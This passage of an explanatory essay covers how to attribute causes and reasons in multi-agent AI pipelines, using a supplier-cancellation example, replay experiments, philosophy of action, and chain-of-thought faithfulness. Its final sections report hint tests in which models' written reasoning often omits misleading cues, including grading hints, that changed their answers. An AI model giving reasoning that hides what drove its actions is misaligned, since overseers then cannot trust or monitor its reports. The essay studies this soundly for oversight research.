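Now suppose the wholesaler keeps the second risk agent as a backup that runs only if the first raises no flag. The first agent raises a flag, so the backup never runs. The but-for test fails again, because without the first flag the backup would have read the memo and raised its own.

Here most people would say that the first flag caused the cancellation, and Halpern's definition agrees. In the actual run the backup raised no flag. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first flag, the planning agent has no flags and the contract is not cancelled. In the standard example from philosophy, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw is the cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove her throw, the bottle doesn't break.

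To test the first flag under Halpern's definition, an investigator has to delete it and keep the backup switched off while the pipeline reruns. Otherwise the backup will trigger, the contract will be cancelled again, and the flag will seem to have made no difference.

### How a replay works

A replay keeps everything before a chosen step as it was, makes one change and lets the pipeline continue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a simple version for agents that search for documents. The researchers delete one of the ten documents an agent received at a search step, reuse the recorded steps before that point and rerun the search from there. They repeat this for every document at every step. They attribute any change in the agent's later behavior to the missing document, which is valid only if the agent would have behaved the same way again with all ten documents.

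Models often don't repeat themselves, so it is better to run each version many times and compare how often the outcome occurs. For the wholesaler's planning step, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Change to the planning agent's context | Recommended cancelling |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| First flag deleted | 19 of 20 |
| Second flag deleted | 20 of 20 |
| Instruction to reduce suppliers deleted | 20 of 20 |
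| Both flags deleted | 3 of 20 |

The flags together clearly made a difference. The drop from 20 to 19 could easily be chance. The instruction to reduce suppliers might explain the three recommendations made without any flags, but the wholesaler would have to delete the flags and the instruction together to find out.

The first row is as important as the others. If the agent had recommended cancelling in only 12 of 20 runs with nothing changed, the original decision would have been partly luck, and a fall to 11 after some deletion would mean nothing. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this comparison into their scoring. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. Its score is

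causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

where each rate comes from five continuations by the original agent. The tasks come from a simulated back office of an online retailer, with refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points.

With five continuations, each rate can only be a multiple of 20%, so the score for a single failure is coarse. Canale and Soulis also point out that an effective repair can come later than the earliest cause of the failure. The manager could have saved the wholesaler's contract by refusing, even though the false figure was introduced in the memo.

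A replay must also avoid doing real damage, such as cancelling another contract. Sardianos and colleagues propose returning each tool's recorded response instead of running the tool again. This works as long as the altered run makes the same calls. If the planning agent responded to the missing flags by asking for delivery records, there would be no recorded response to return. A simulated environment such as the retailer's can answer new calls, but someone has to build it.

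### Redrawing a step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a program that does this for a single agent. It represents a run as

s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

where s₀ is the starting context, each a is an action, each o is the tool result that follows, and y is a score for the outcome. The program can make five changes at a step: force a particular action, replace the tool result, edit the context, switch to another model from there on, or redraw the action. Redrawing means asking the same model again with the same context. It changes nothing deliberately, so it measures how much the outcome depended on chance at that step. For a run that ended badly, the effect of step k is

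effect = 1 − P(bad outcome | step k redrawn).

Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, which makes it hard to tell which step made the difference. Shah's example is a customer-service agent that looks up an order, decides to give a refund it shouldn't, and issues the refund. Redrawing the lookup may prevent the refund, but only because the agent then makes the decision again. Redrawing the step that issues the refund has no effect, because the agent has already decided. Shah therefore identifies the cause as the latest step whose redrawing has an effect clearly different from zero, which here is the decision.

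This rule could identify no decisive step in the wholesaler's run. The monitoring agent might write 9% every time it reads the stale spreadsheet, the risk agents might flag any supplier above 5%, and the planning agent might always follow its one-flag rule. Redrawing any of these steps would then give the same result. A step can be decisive even if its output never varies, so the owner would need to make one of the other four changes, such as replacing the spreadsheet's contents with the current delivery records.

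Redrawing single steps also gives poor results when two steps cause a failure only in combination. Each step appears fully responsible if the other stays wrong, but may appear to matter very little if the other is redrawn too. Shah's program handles this with Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It adds the steps one at a time in different orders and averages how much each raises the chance of failure.

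One of Shah's tests used an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The reported totals imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn.

| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One of the two | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Keeping a step as recorded raises the chance of failure by 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it comes first in the order, and by 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it comes second. The average is 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for a third step that didn't matter.

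These estimates are close, but Shah tested the method only on artificial runs whose causes were known in advance. Such tests are a sensible start, since nobody knows the true causes in most real runs. They don't show how well the method works with long contexts or with tools that change the outside world.

### Replacing a step

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, look for steps that someone could have corrected. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the step's Causal Responsibility Score (CRS) is

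CRS(step) = 1 if at least one correction makes the run succeed, otherwise 0.

The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on tasks in maths, programming, web search and medical research. However, it executed the corrected runs only for the programming tasks, where software could run the code. For the other tasks, a model predicted what the later steps would have produced. These predicted successes make up 354 of the 555 repairs, so nearly two thirds of the repairs weren't tested by a full replay.

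The score also doesn't control for luck. Suppose a run would succeed 20% of the time if the agent simply tried again. Three useless corrections would then have a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of producing at least one success, which would give the step a score of 1. Canale and Soulis's comparison with the original action is designed to remove such successes.

In the wholesaler's pipeline, both risk agents would score 0, because correcting either one leaves the other's flag in place. The method changes one step at a time, so it can't detect a cause made up of two steps.

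### Changing what the agent remembers

An agent's late steps depend on a long history, and a reader can easily mistake something in that history for a cause. If an agent makes several small mistakes, fills up its context and then fails, a reader might blame the accumulated mistakes, but the agent might have failed with any history of that length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticize an earlier study for inferring causes this way. A language model sorted more than 3,100 runs into seven categories of failure, one of which was the accumulation of errors in the history, but the researchers never resumed a run from the middle to check whether those errors caused the failure.

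Their own data on attacks through outside services have the same weakness. After adjusting for the type of attack and the type of unsafe behaviour, they estimated that the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for these attacks as for attacks through local files and similar sources. The 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so either route could be the more dangerous.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should have evidence from an experiment. The same agent should continue from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the respect the explanation names. They distinguish four kinds of change:

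| Change | What the researcher does | Example for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Corrects the errors | A risk agent reads a memo that gives 3% |
| Provenance swap | Attributes the same text to a different source | The 9% memo appears to come from the manager |
| Placebo history | Substitutes harmless text of the same length | The memo is about office supplies |
| Counterfactual injection | Inserts an error, an old value or a summary | The stale 9% goes into a run that had the correct figure |

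A healed history would show whether the false figure mattered, and a placebo would help separate the effect of the memo's content from that of its length. A provenance swap would show whether the risk agent gives the same words more weight when they come from one source than from another. In one experiment, moving a false claim from a model's own thoughts to a message from a user, a tool or memory made the model 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct it explicitly, depending on the model.

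The edited history has to match the state of the world. After the execution agent has cancelled the contract, an experimenter can delete every mention of the cancellation from the agent's context, but the supplier's system will still show it, which puts the agent in a situation that could never have arisen. To measure everything the cancellation changed, the experimenter has to start the replay before it happened.

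Few researchers have run replay experiments. Two AI coders examined summaries of 41 papers about agent failures. One found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three. The papers came from Pakhomov and Nijkamp's reading list, and the summaries may have left out details, so these counts don't describe the whole field.

### Identical snapshots that departed from the live run

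Restoring a state is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested their own software for saving and restoring a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They took snapshots of 24 states partway through tasks, restored them and had a fixed program finish each task. The test used no language model, so none of the variation could come from one.

A computer usually gets its "random" numbers from a long sequence determined by a starting number, called a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. The live run had used part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't record how much. Each restored copy therefore restarted the sequence from the beginning. As a result, all the copies of a state had the same tool failures as one another, but these often differed from the live run's.

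| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run, after also restoring the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

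A developer who checked the copies only against one another would have found that they agreed perfectly and trusted a faulty replay. Checking only the final result would also have missed the fault. The program retried failed calls until they worked, so every run of a given task got the same final grade.

In a second environment, the researchers restored a copy of the database files, but the software silently kept using the old data in its memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the original.

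These results show that a replay can look exact when it isn't, but not how often this leads to a wrong conclusion about an agent. The environment was artificial, and nobody has measured whether such differences change what a language model does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also say they chose the version of the test in the table as their main result after seeing the alternatives. In the other version, where all tasks shared one seed, the restored copies differed from the live run in 18 and 24 of the 24 states.

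They recommend continuing an unedited copy of the run and measuring how closely it matches the original before drawing conclusions from an edited one. They found no earlier replay method that reported such a measurement. Canale and Soulis come closer, because their software repeats every recorded action before the change and checks that each tool result is byte-for-byte identical. Claims about rates don't require an exact match, but the unedited copies should lead to the same outcomes about as often as the live system does.

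### Models that nobody can rerun exactly

A model that runs on a provider's computers may give different answers to identical requests, even with the same seed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested one such model this way, none of the four repeated calls they could compare gave the same answer, while all 34 calls on a server they controlled did. Four calls are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp couldn't tell whether the provider had ignored the seed.

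A replay can differ from the original run partly because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server processes many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change that order. A tiny difference may be enough to change a word, and then everything the model writes afterwards. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) therefore treats a replay as exact only if the model is fixed and the server handles one request at a time. For a provider's model, it repeats the replay and reports a range for how much the change being tested reduced the risk of the outcome, and how closely the replayed actions matched the recorded ones.

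The wholesaler could still learn a good deal from such a model by running the planning step many times with the flags and many times without them, during the same period. This would show how much the flags affect the current model's output. If the provider has replaced the model since the cancellation, the result may not hold for the model that made the recommendation. Sardianos and colleagues warn that when a provider changes versions without notice, an investigator may have no way to estimate the original effect, and should then make no causal claim.

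### Measuring the effect of a group

A replay can remove several agents at once, which is how the wholesaler would discover that the two flags mattered together. Sardianos and colleagues propose a number that compares the effect of removing a whole group with the effects of removing its members one at a time. The effect v of a group is the fall in the probability of the outcome when the group is absent and everyone else is free to respond. The measure is

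ρ = (joint effect − sum of the single effects) ÷ joint effect.

Removing both risk agents prevents the cancellation, so their joint effect is 1. Removing either one alone has no effect, so ρ = (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. A value near 1 means that the group made the difference although no single member did.

Now take all five agents in the pipeline. Removing the monitoring, planning or execution agent prevents the cancellation, and removing either risk agent still does nothing. The single effects add up to 3, while the joint effect is still 1:

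ρ = (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2.

A simple chain of three agents, each of them essential, also scores −2, so the total gives no sign of the redundancy. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the measure behaves in systems that mix chains with redundancy. Most real pipelines probably mix the two. The wholesaler could instead calculate the score for every smaller group, but five agents form 26 groups of two or more, and each group needs its own set of replays.

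A high score isn't a sign that anything is wrong, because companies duplicate agents to keep work going when one fails or to catch what a first check missed. Sardianos and colleagues note that redundancy built for reliability produces the same pattern as any other redundancy.

Du and Chen instead grade each event separately, using Halpern's definition. An event's grade is 1 divided by the total of the number of events in the smallest cause it belongs to and the number of facts held fixed. The grade follows an older measure by Chockler and Halpern, 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other facts that must change before the event makes a difference. Sardianos and colleagues reject the older measure here because the newer definition allows no facts to change except the cause. The table shows the grade and the group measure for three ways of using two risk agents.

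| Design | Removing one flag | Actual cause | Grade | ρ for the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise a flag, one is enough | Contract still cancelled | The two flags together | 1/2 each | 1 |
| One raises a flag, the backup stays idle | Contract still cancelled, because the backup steps in | The single flag | 1/2 for the flag, 0 for the backup | 1 |
| Both raise a flag, both are needed | Contract saved | Each flag | 1 each | −1 |

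The group measure separates the last design from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that acted from one that only stood by. Shapley values, which Sardianos and colleagues use to divide responsibility, do worse here. Calculated from the same removals, they would give each agent, including the backup that did nothing, 1/2 in all three designs. The trace shows which agents ran, so it makes sense to check it before assigning credit.

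### Whether people assign responsibility in the same way

These numbers are not percentages of blame. Du and Chen say that their grades need not add up to 1, and in the third design above they add up to 2. One could still hope a formal measure would rank agents roughly as people do.

Saxena, Triantafyllou and Radanović (2026), in *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, used a large survey to compare people's judgements of responsibility with several measures based on actual causation. Participants judged players in a modified version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards to win prizes. No measure consistently matched their judgements. The amount of information players had when making their decisions influenced the judgements, as did participants' biases about particular players.

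The formal measures also give different results from one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) simulated the same game and found that Halpern's definition often violated two properties the researchers thought a definition of cause should have. When they corrected for this, the total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility reached 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

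People may also judge AI agents differently from humans. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a person who set a harmless goal and an AI that used illegal means to achieve it. They rated the AI higher than the person on both causality and blame.

A replay's result can be correct even when it doesn't match human judgement. Whether the contract would have survived without the two flags doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the risk agents. But people who ask who was responsible also care about what each party knew, and the risk agents couldn't have known that the spreadsheet was stale. Sardianos and colleagues, citing the Goofspiel survey, designed their system to report the evidence and the measures without giving a verdict.

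## Causal histories and reasons

Replays can show what made a difference to the cancellation, but the owner may also want to know the planning agent's reason for recommending it. A complete causal account would include that reason if a consideration must help produce an act to be the reason for it, which seems plausible. Some philosophers reject this requirement, and those who accept it agree that most causes of an act are not reasons for it.

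### Everything that led to the cancellation

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is everything that helped cause it. The history of a car crash includes an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, along with their own causes, going back to the birth of the driver's grandmother and beyond. When people disagree about "the" cause of the crash, Lewis thinks they usually disagree only about which part of this history matters for their purposes.

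The history of the cancelled contract includes the stale spreadsheet, the flags and the manager's approval. It also includes the training of the model and the hiring of whoever wrote the one-flag rule. Nobody could state all of it, so every explanation covers only part of it. An explanation can also be negative. If the owner suspects that a competitor planted the memo, learning that nobody did is informative.

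People often narrow the selection by asking a contrastive question, which asks why one thing happened rather than another. Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979, rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also part of the history, but it would have been part of the history of a trip to any of the other three cities.

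The owner could do the same. If the question is "Why did we drop this supplier rather than another?", the answer is the flags, because the instruction to reduce the number of suppliers would have been a cause whichever supplier was dropped. The one-flag rule answers "Why did we cancel instead of sending a warning?", since the flags could equally have led to a warning.

Even a good answer to a contrastive question, such as that the spreadsheet was out of date, need not be anybody's reason.

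### Reasons that justify, motivate or explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason and illustrates them with Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into believing she is unfaithful. The table's last column is based on the assumptions that the planning agent can have reasons and that the flags repeated the 9% figure.

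| Kind of reason | What it is | Othello | The planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | A fact that counts in favour of the act | None, because Desdemona is faithful | Lateness would be one, but the true rate is within the limit |
| Motivating | The consideration in the light of which the agent acted | Desdemona has been unfaithful | The supplier is late with 9% of its orders |
| Explanatory | A fact that explains the act | Othello believes that she has been unfaithful, and he is jealous | The flags gave a rate of 9%, and the spreadsheet was stale |

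The false 9% can therefore be the planning agent's reason without justifying anything. Some philosophers object that a falsehood can't be a reason, because it sounds contradictory to say "The agent's reason was that the supplier was often late, but the supplier wasn't often late." They call the falsehood an apparent reason instead. The choice of term matters little to the owner, who needs to find out what the agent treated as true.

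A more serious dispute concerns justification. Perspectivists think that what someone has reason to do depends partly on what they believe. On their view, a man handed a glass of petrol that looks like gin and tonic has a reason to drink it, and the planning agent had a reason to recommend cancelling. Their opponents reply that a reasonable mistake can excuse an action without justifying it. A host who unknowingly serves a poisoned cake did the wrong thing but may not deserve blame. The opponents' description fits the wholesaler better, because the manager may have an excuse but the supplier still lost its contract over a wrong figure.

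The cancellation might also have a justification that nobody acted on. If the wholesaler really has too many suppliers, that is a reason to end some contracts, whether or not the planning agent gave it any weight.

Even a true figure would leave some difficulties. If the supplier's performance had worsened since the last update, it might by coincidence have been late with 9% of its orders. An auditor who only compared the memo with current records would then find nothing wrong. But several philosophers hold that an agent acts in the light of a fact only if it knows the fact, and a figure from an old spreadsheet that happens to be right isn't knowledge. Others think a true belief can be enough.

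### Where a reason comes from

Psychologists make a related distinction between a person's reason and its background. In *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, Knobe and Malle give two explanations of why Jessie punished her son. One is that she thought he had broken the window, and the other is that she is a tyrant. Jessie might have thought "he broke the window, so I should punish him", but not "I am a tyrant, so I should punish him". Her belief about the window is her reason, and her character is part of what they call the causal history of that reason.

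The same test works on the cancelled contract. "The supplier is often late" could be a premise in an argument for cancelling. "The spreadsheet is three weeks old" fails the test, because anyone who considered it would have been less inclined to cancel. "The developer who wrote the one-flag rule was cautious" also fails, although it may explain why one flag was enough.

The philosopher Fred Dretske divided causes into those that trigger behaviour and those that structure it. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* uses the example of a computer cursor. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. The arrival of the flags triggered the planning agent's behaviour. The structuring causes, which include the one-flag rule and the training that led the model to follow instructions, explain why flags produce a recommendation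 to cancel instead of a warning.

Dretske thought that reasons explain behaviour as structuring causes. As Ludwig (1993) describes the theory in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, an internal state becomes a belief by gaining control over behaviour because of what it indicated about the world. Ludwig objects that people who ask for someone's reasons aren't asking about that person's learning history, and that we could explain a man's actions by his reasons even if he had come into existence five minutes ago.

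Ludwig also points out that a belief has no fixed effect. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall, depending on what else they believe and want, so it is hard to see how a history of learning one response could explain all the others. Similarly, the owner may be able to use the model's training to explain why the planning agent follows instructions in general, but cannot tell from it which consideration the agent acted on here.

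### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the 1963 paper that did most to change this view.

Davidson holds that the basic reason for an act consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. The attitude can be a desire, a principle or a passing fancy. The wholesaler's manager, for example, might want to avoid late suppliers and believe that cancelling this contract would do so.

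Such a pair gives a reason for an act only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and, without realizing it, alerts a prowler. These are the same act, but his reason for turning on the light is not a reason for alerting the prowler. Similarly, the manager had a reason to drop a late supplier but none to drop a punctual one, although a single click did both.

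The argument that reasons are causes is short:

1. Someone can have a reason for an act, and perform the act, without acting for that reason.
2. It is therefore not enough that the reason fits the act. The person must have acted *because* of it.
3. The best available account of this "because" is that the reason caused the act.

The manager might have believed the 9% figure and wanted punctual suppliers, yet clicked "approve" because of a grudge against the supplier's sales director. The figure would then fit the approval without being the manager's reason for it. The second step is hard to deny, but the third is weaker because it rests mainly on the lack of a real alternative, as Speaks (2004) observes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*.

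### Reasons as interpretations

Davidson's opponents thought that reasons could explain an act without being its causes. One of them, Elizabeth Anscombe, argued in *Intention* (1957) that an act is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "why?" and expect a reason. For Anscombe, the answer shows what the person was doing and what seemed worthwhile about it, but need not report an earlier mental event that caused the movement. A driver who says "I'm signalling a turn" explains their raised arm by describing the act more fully.

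Davidson agrees that reasons redescribe acts, but denies that this rules out causation. Calling an injury a burn also redescribes it, and does so by giving its cause. The driver may have had a reason to signal but raised the arm to wave to a friend, so describing the act as signalling is correct only if that reason was why the driver raised the arm. Most philosophers have sided with Davidson, and another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the causal view dominant, though the debate continues.

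Daniel Dennett extended the idea of interpretation to machines. To take what he called the intentional stance, we assume that a system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, if the predictions are reliable, the system has those beliefs and desires, even if it has no separate internal state for each one. His best-known example is a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, thought it should get its queen out early. The description was a useful guide to how the program played, although nothing in its code stated such a rule.

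### Two reasons that fit one trace

The disagreement matters when more than one reason would make sense of the same act. Suppose the planning agent would have recommended cancelling even without the flags, because the instruction to reduce the number of suppliers was enough. The trace would be identical, with the same flags, instruction and recommendation, and would not show whether the agent acted on the lateness, the number of suppliers or both.

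Replays would show that either text was sufficient for the recommendation and that neither was necessary, but not which of them the agent acted on in the original run. Asking which reason was better wouldn't settle this either. In a later essay, Davidson argues that the reason with the greatest causal force need not be the one the agent considers strongest.

In ordinary software, it may be easy to find out what led to a cancellation. If the code first checks for flags and looks at the number of suppliers only when it finds no flags, the log will show which check led to the cancellation. A language model has no such branches to inspect, because the text about flags and the text about suppliers enter the same calculation.

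If Davidson is right, there may still be a fact about which consideration caused the decision, even if nobody can discover it. On Dennett's approach, the owner would look for a pattern across many decisions. If the agent cancels flagged suppliers when there is no instruction to reduce numbers, and unflagged ones when there is, it responds to both considerations, and there may be nothing more to find out about this particular run. Dennett's view seems more plausible for a language model, at least until someone shows that the two texts affect its output by separate routes. People also act for two reasons at once, like the person in the *Reasons for Action* entry who vacuums early in the morning both because there won't be time later and because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour.

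### A reason that works in the wrong way

Even when a reason fits an act and causes it, the agent may not have acted for that reason. Speaks quotes Davidson's example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens. The want and the belief caused the climber to let go, but he didn't choose to. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

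In a pipeline, a memo can cause a decision even though what it reports is not the reason for the decision. For example, a memo reporting that a supplier was late might go straight to the planning agent with so many pages of delivery records attached that the context overflows. The software makes room by removing the oldest text, which includes the rule about late suppliers. Without the rule, the agent makes no recommendation, and a badly chosen default in the code cancels any contract under review that has no recommendation. The supplier's lateness would have been a reason to cancel, but the memo caused the cancellation only because of its length.

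A placebo memo, equally long but about office supplies, would reveal this, because the pipeline would still cancel the contract.

That test would miss a chain in which the content matters in the wrong way, as it does for the climber. For example, a crude filter might cancel any contract whose memo contains the word "late". A memo about office supplies would not trigger it, so the replay would make the reported lateness look like the reason. Changing the figure is more revealing. An agent that acts on the 5% rule should recommend cancelling at 6% and keeping the supplier at 4%, whereas the filter would cancel in both cases.

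Davidson's theory must therefore also require that the reason cause the act "in the right way". Speaks mentions two proposals for what this means. For a simple movement, the reason must continue to guide it, and for a more complex act, events must follow the agent's plan. Speaks asks whether Davidson's "because" is any clearer than his opponents' if nobody can say exactly what the right way is. The causal view at least gives an investigator a reason to trace how the memo led to the cancellation. A list of inputs that made a difference would not reveal the overflow.

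### Agents with stored beliefs and goals

Engineers can build agents whose reasons are much easier to look up. A belief–desire–intention (BDI) agent is a program with explicit goals, conditions it treats as beliefs, and a stored set of plans. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) represents these as a tree. Each goal branches into the ways of achieving it, each of which may have a condition.

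In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor, free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from Ann's office if Ann is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it picked up the card, the software gives six factors:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
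- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

To explain why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the software removes every factor that would apply to both choices. This leaves only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The method turns Lewis's treatment of the Melbourne trip into an algorithm. On 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length once the full explanation had more than ten factors.

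The beliefs in these answers are conditions that govern what the program can do or choose, so they are a good guide to what led to the action. The preferences are less reliable because the basic method is to assume that the agent preferred the option it took to any other available option, which would be false if the agent picked at random. Winikoff notes that developers can add information about values to the tree to give a more precise account of a preference.

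A planning agent of this kind might store "late rate above 5%" as a belief and "avoid late suppliers" as a goal. Its explanation could give the correct reasons for its recommendation to cancel and still repeat the false figure.

Accurate explanations don't always reassure people. Winikoff analysed 104 participants' responses to scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones. On a scale with a maximum of 5, the median trust scores were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But in two of the six scenarios, full explanations left people less confident that the system had acted correctly than no explanation at all.

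When asked directly which kind they preferred, participants chose the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suggests that participants may have had a different comparison in mind, and recommends letting users name the alternative.

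### Whether language-model agents have reasons

A language-model agent has no tree of goals and conditions to consult. The instruction to reduce the number of suppliers is a sentence in its context, and nothing in the software marks it as a goal the agent has adopted. Tools that describe what such an agent takes for granted have to infer it. Vineis and colleagues infer it from the agent's next action. An agent that flagged every supplier as late, whatever the records showed, could look just as sure that the suppliers were late as an agent that had read the records.

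Davidson's view makes it easiest to argue against ascribing reasons to these agents, because it requires a belief and a favourable attitude that together cause the act. A sentence in the model's context is neither. The model receives many sentences that it doesn't act on, and somebody would have to show that the relevant ones put it into states that work as beliefs and wants do. Reasons are also easy to ascribe too freely. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* illustrates the basic pattern with a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will warm it, and closes the switch. The description fits, but it adds little to an account of how the thermostat works.

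Another, weaker objection is that the planning agent's supposed wish for fewer suppliers disappears as soon as someone deletes a line from its instructions. But Davidson allows a momentary fancy to be part of a reason.

The case in favour begins with Ludwig's point that a belief has different effects when combined with different aims. A thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold has only one effect, whereas a capable language-model agent that reads the 9% figure might recommend cancelling, order extra stock or draft a complaint, depending on its task. Descriptions in terms of reasons help predict such flexible behaviour, and on Dennett's view, to have beliefs and desires is to be predictable in this way. The lack of a stored list of reasons does not rule out that an agent has them, since nobody has found such a list in a human brain either.

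How well the description fits is partly an empirical question and may differ between agents. If rewording that preserved the meaning often reversed the planning agent's recommendation, there would be no stable pattern to interpret.

The owner can use "reason" in a limited sense without settling whether the agent has beliefs. A consideration would count as the agent's reason if it was in the context, favoured the recommendation, and affected the recommendation as such a consideration should. The 9% figure would qualify if the agent recommended keeping suppliers whose rate was under the limit. In the version where either of two considerations was sufficient, the owner would have to vary each with the other removed, and might find that both qualify.

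## Whether an agent's stated reasoning shows why it acted

Many models write out their thinking before they act, and this text is the closest thing in a trace to a record of why the agent acted. It could have shaped the action, unlike the self-reports that coding agents write afterwards. Suppose the wholesaler's planning agent wrote, "Both risk checks flagged this supplier for late deliveries. One flag is enough, so I recommend cancelling." The owner would naturally take this as the reason for the recommendation.

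### Three claims about the text

Researchers call an agent's stated reasoning a chain of thought, or CoT. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) defines a CoT as faithful if it matches the model's true reasoning process. But people who ask whether a CoT is faithful may mean any of three things.

| Claim | What it means | For the planning agent | How to test it |
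|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | The text mentions something that influenced the action. | The flags affected the recommendation, and the text mentions them. | Change the flags, see whether the recommendation changes, and read the text. |
| Influence | The text itself affected the action. | Different reasoning would have led to a different recommendation. | Change the text and see whether the recommendation changes. |
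| Completeness | The text mentions everything that influenced the action. | The instruction to reduce the number of suppliers played no part. | Vary whatever the text leaves out. |

No text is strictly complete, because the model's training also influenced the action, but the owner would be satisfied with a text that covered everything important in the context. Even by that standard, either claim can be true without the other. The text could mention the flags even though the agent would have recommended cancelling no matter what it wrote, or it could shape the recommendation but leave out the instruction.

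### Planting a hint

Most of the evidence on whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers comes from hint tests. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 by adding misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The cues swayed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models that reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

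Those figures come from the summary by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and save its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switches to the hinted option.
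4. For those answers, judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Across 498 questions, the hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the more explicit wording of the hints explains part of the difference, along with possible updates to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgment.

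The test skips answers that the hint didn't change. This is a serious gap for the wholesaler, because the instruction to reduce the number of suppliers could have been enough to produce the recommendation, even though the flags would have produced it anyway. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many didn't mention the cue in those cases either. Leaving it out may be harmless if the cue had no effect, but it's impossible to tell from an unchanged answer whether it had one.

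### How much depends on the judge

Young mainly used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint or only mentioned it. A second method accepted any text that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The overall rate under this second method was 82.6%.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
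|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

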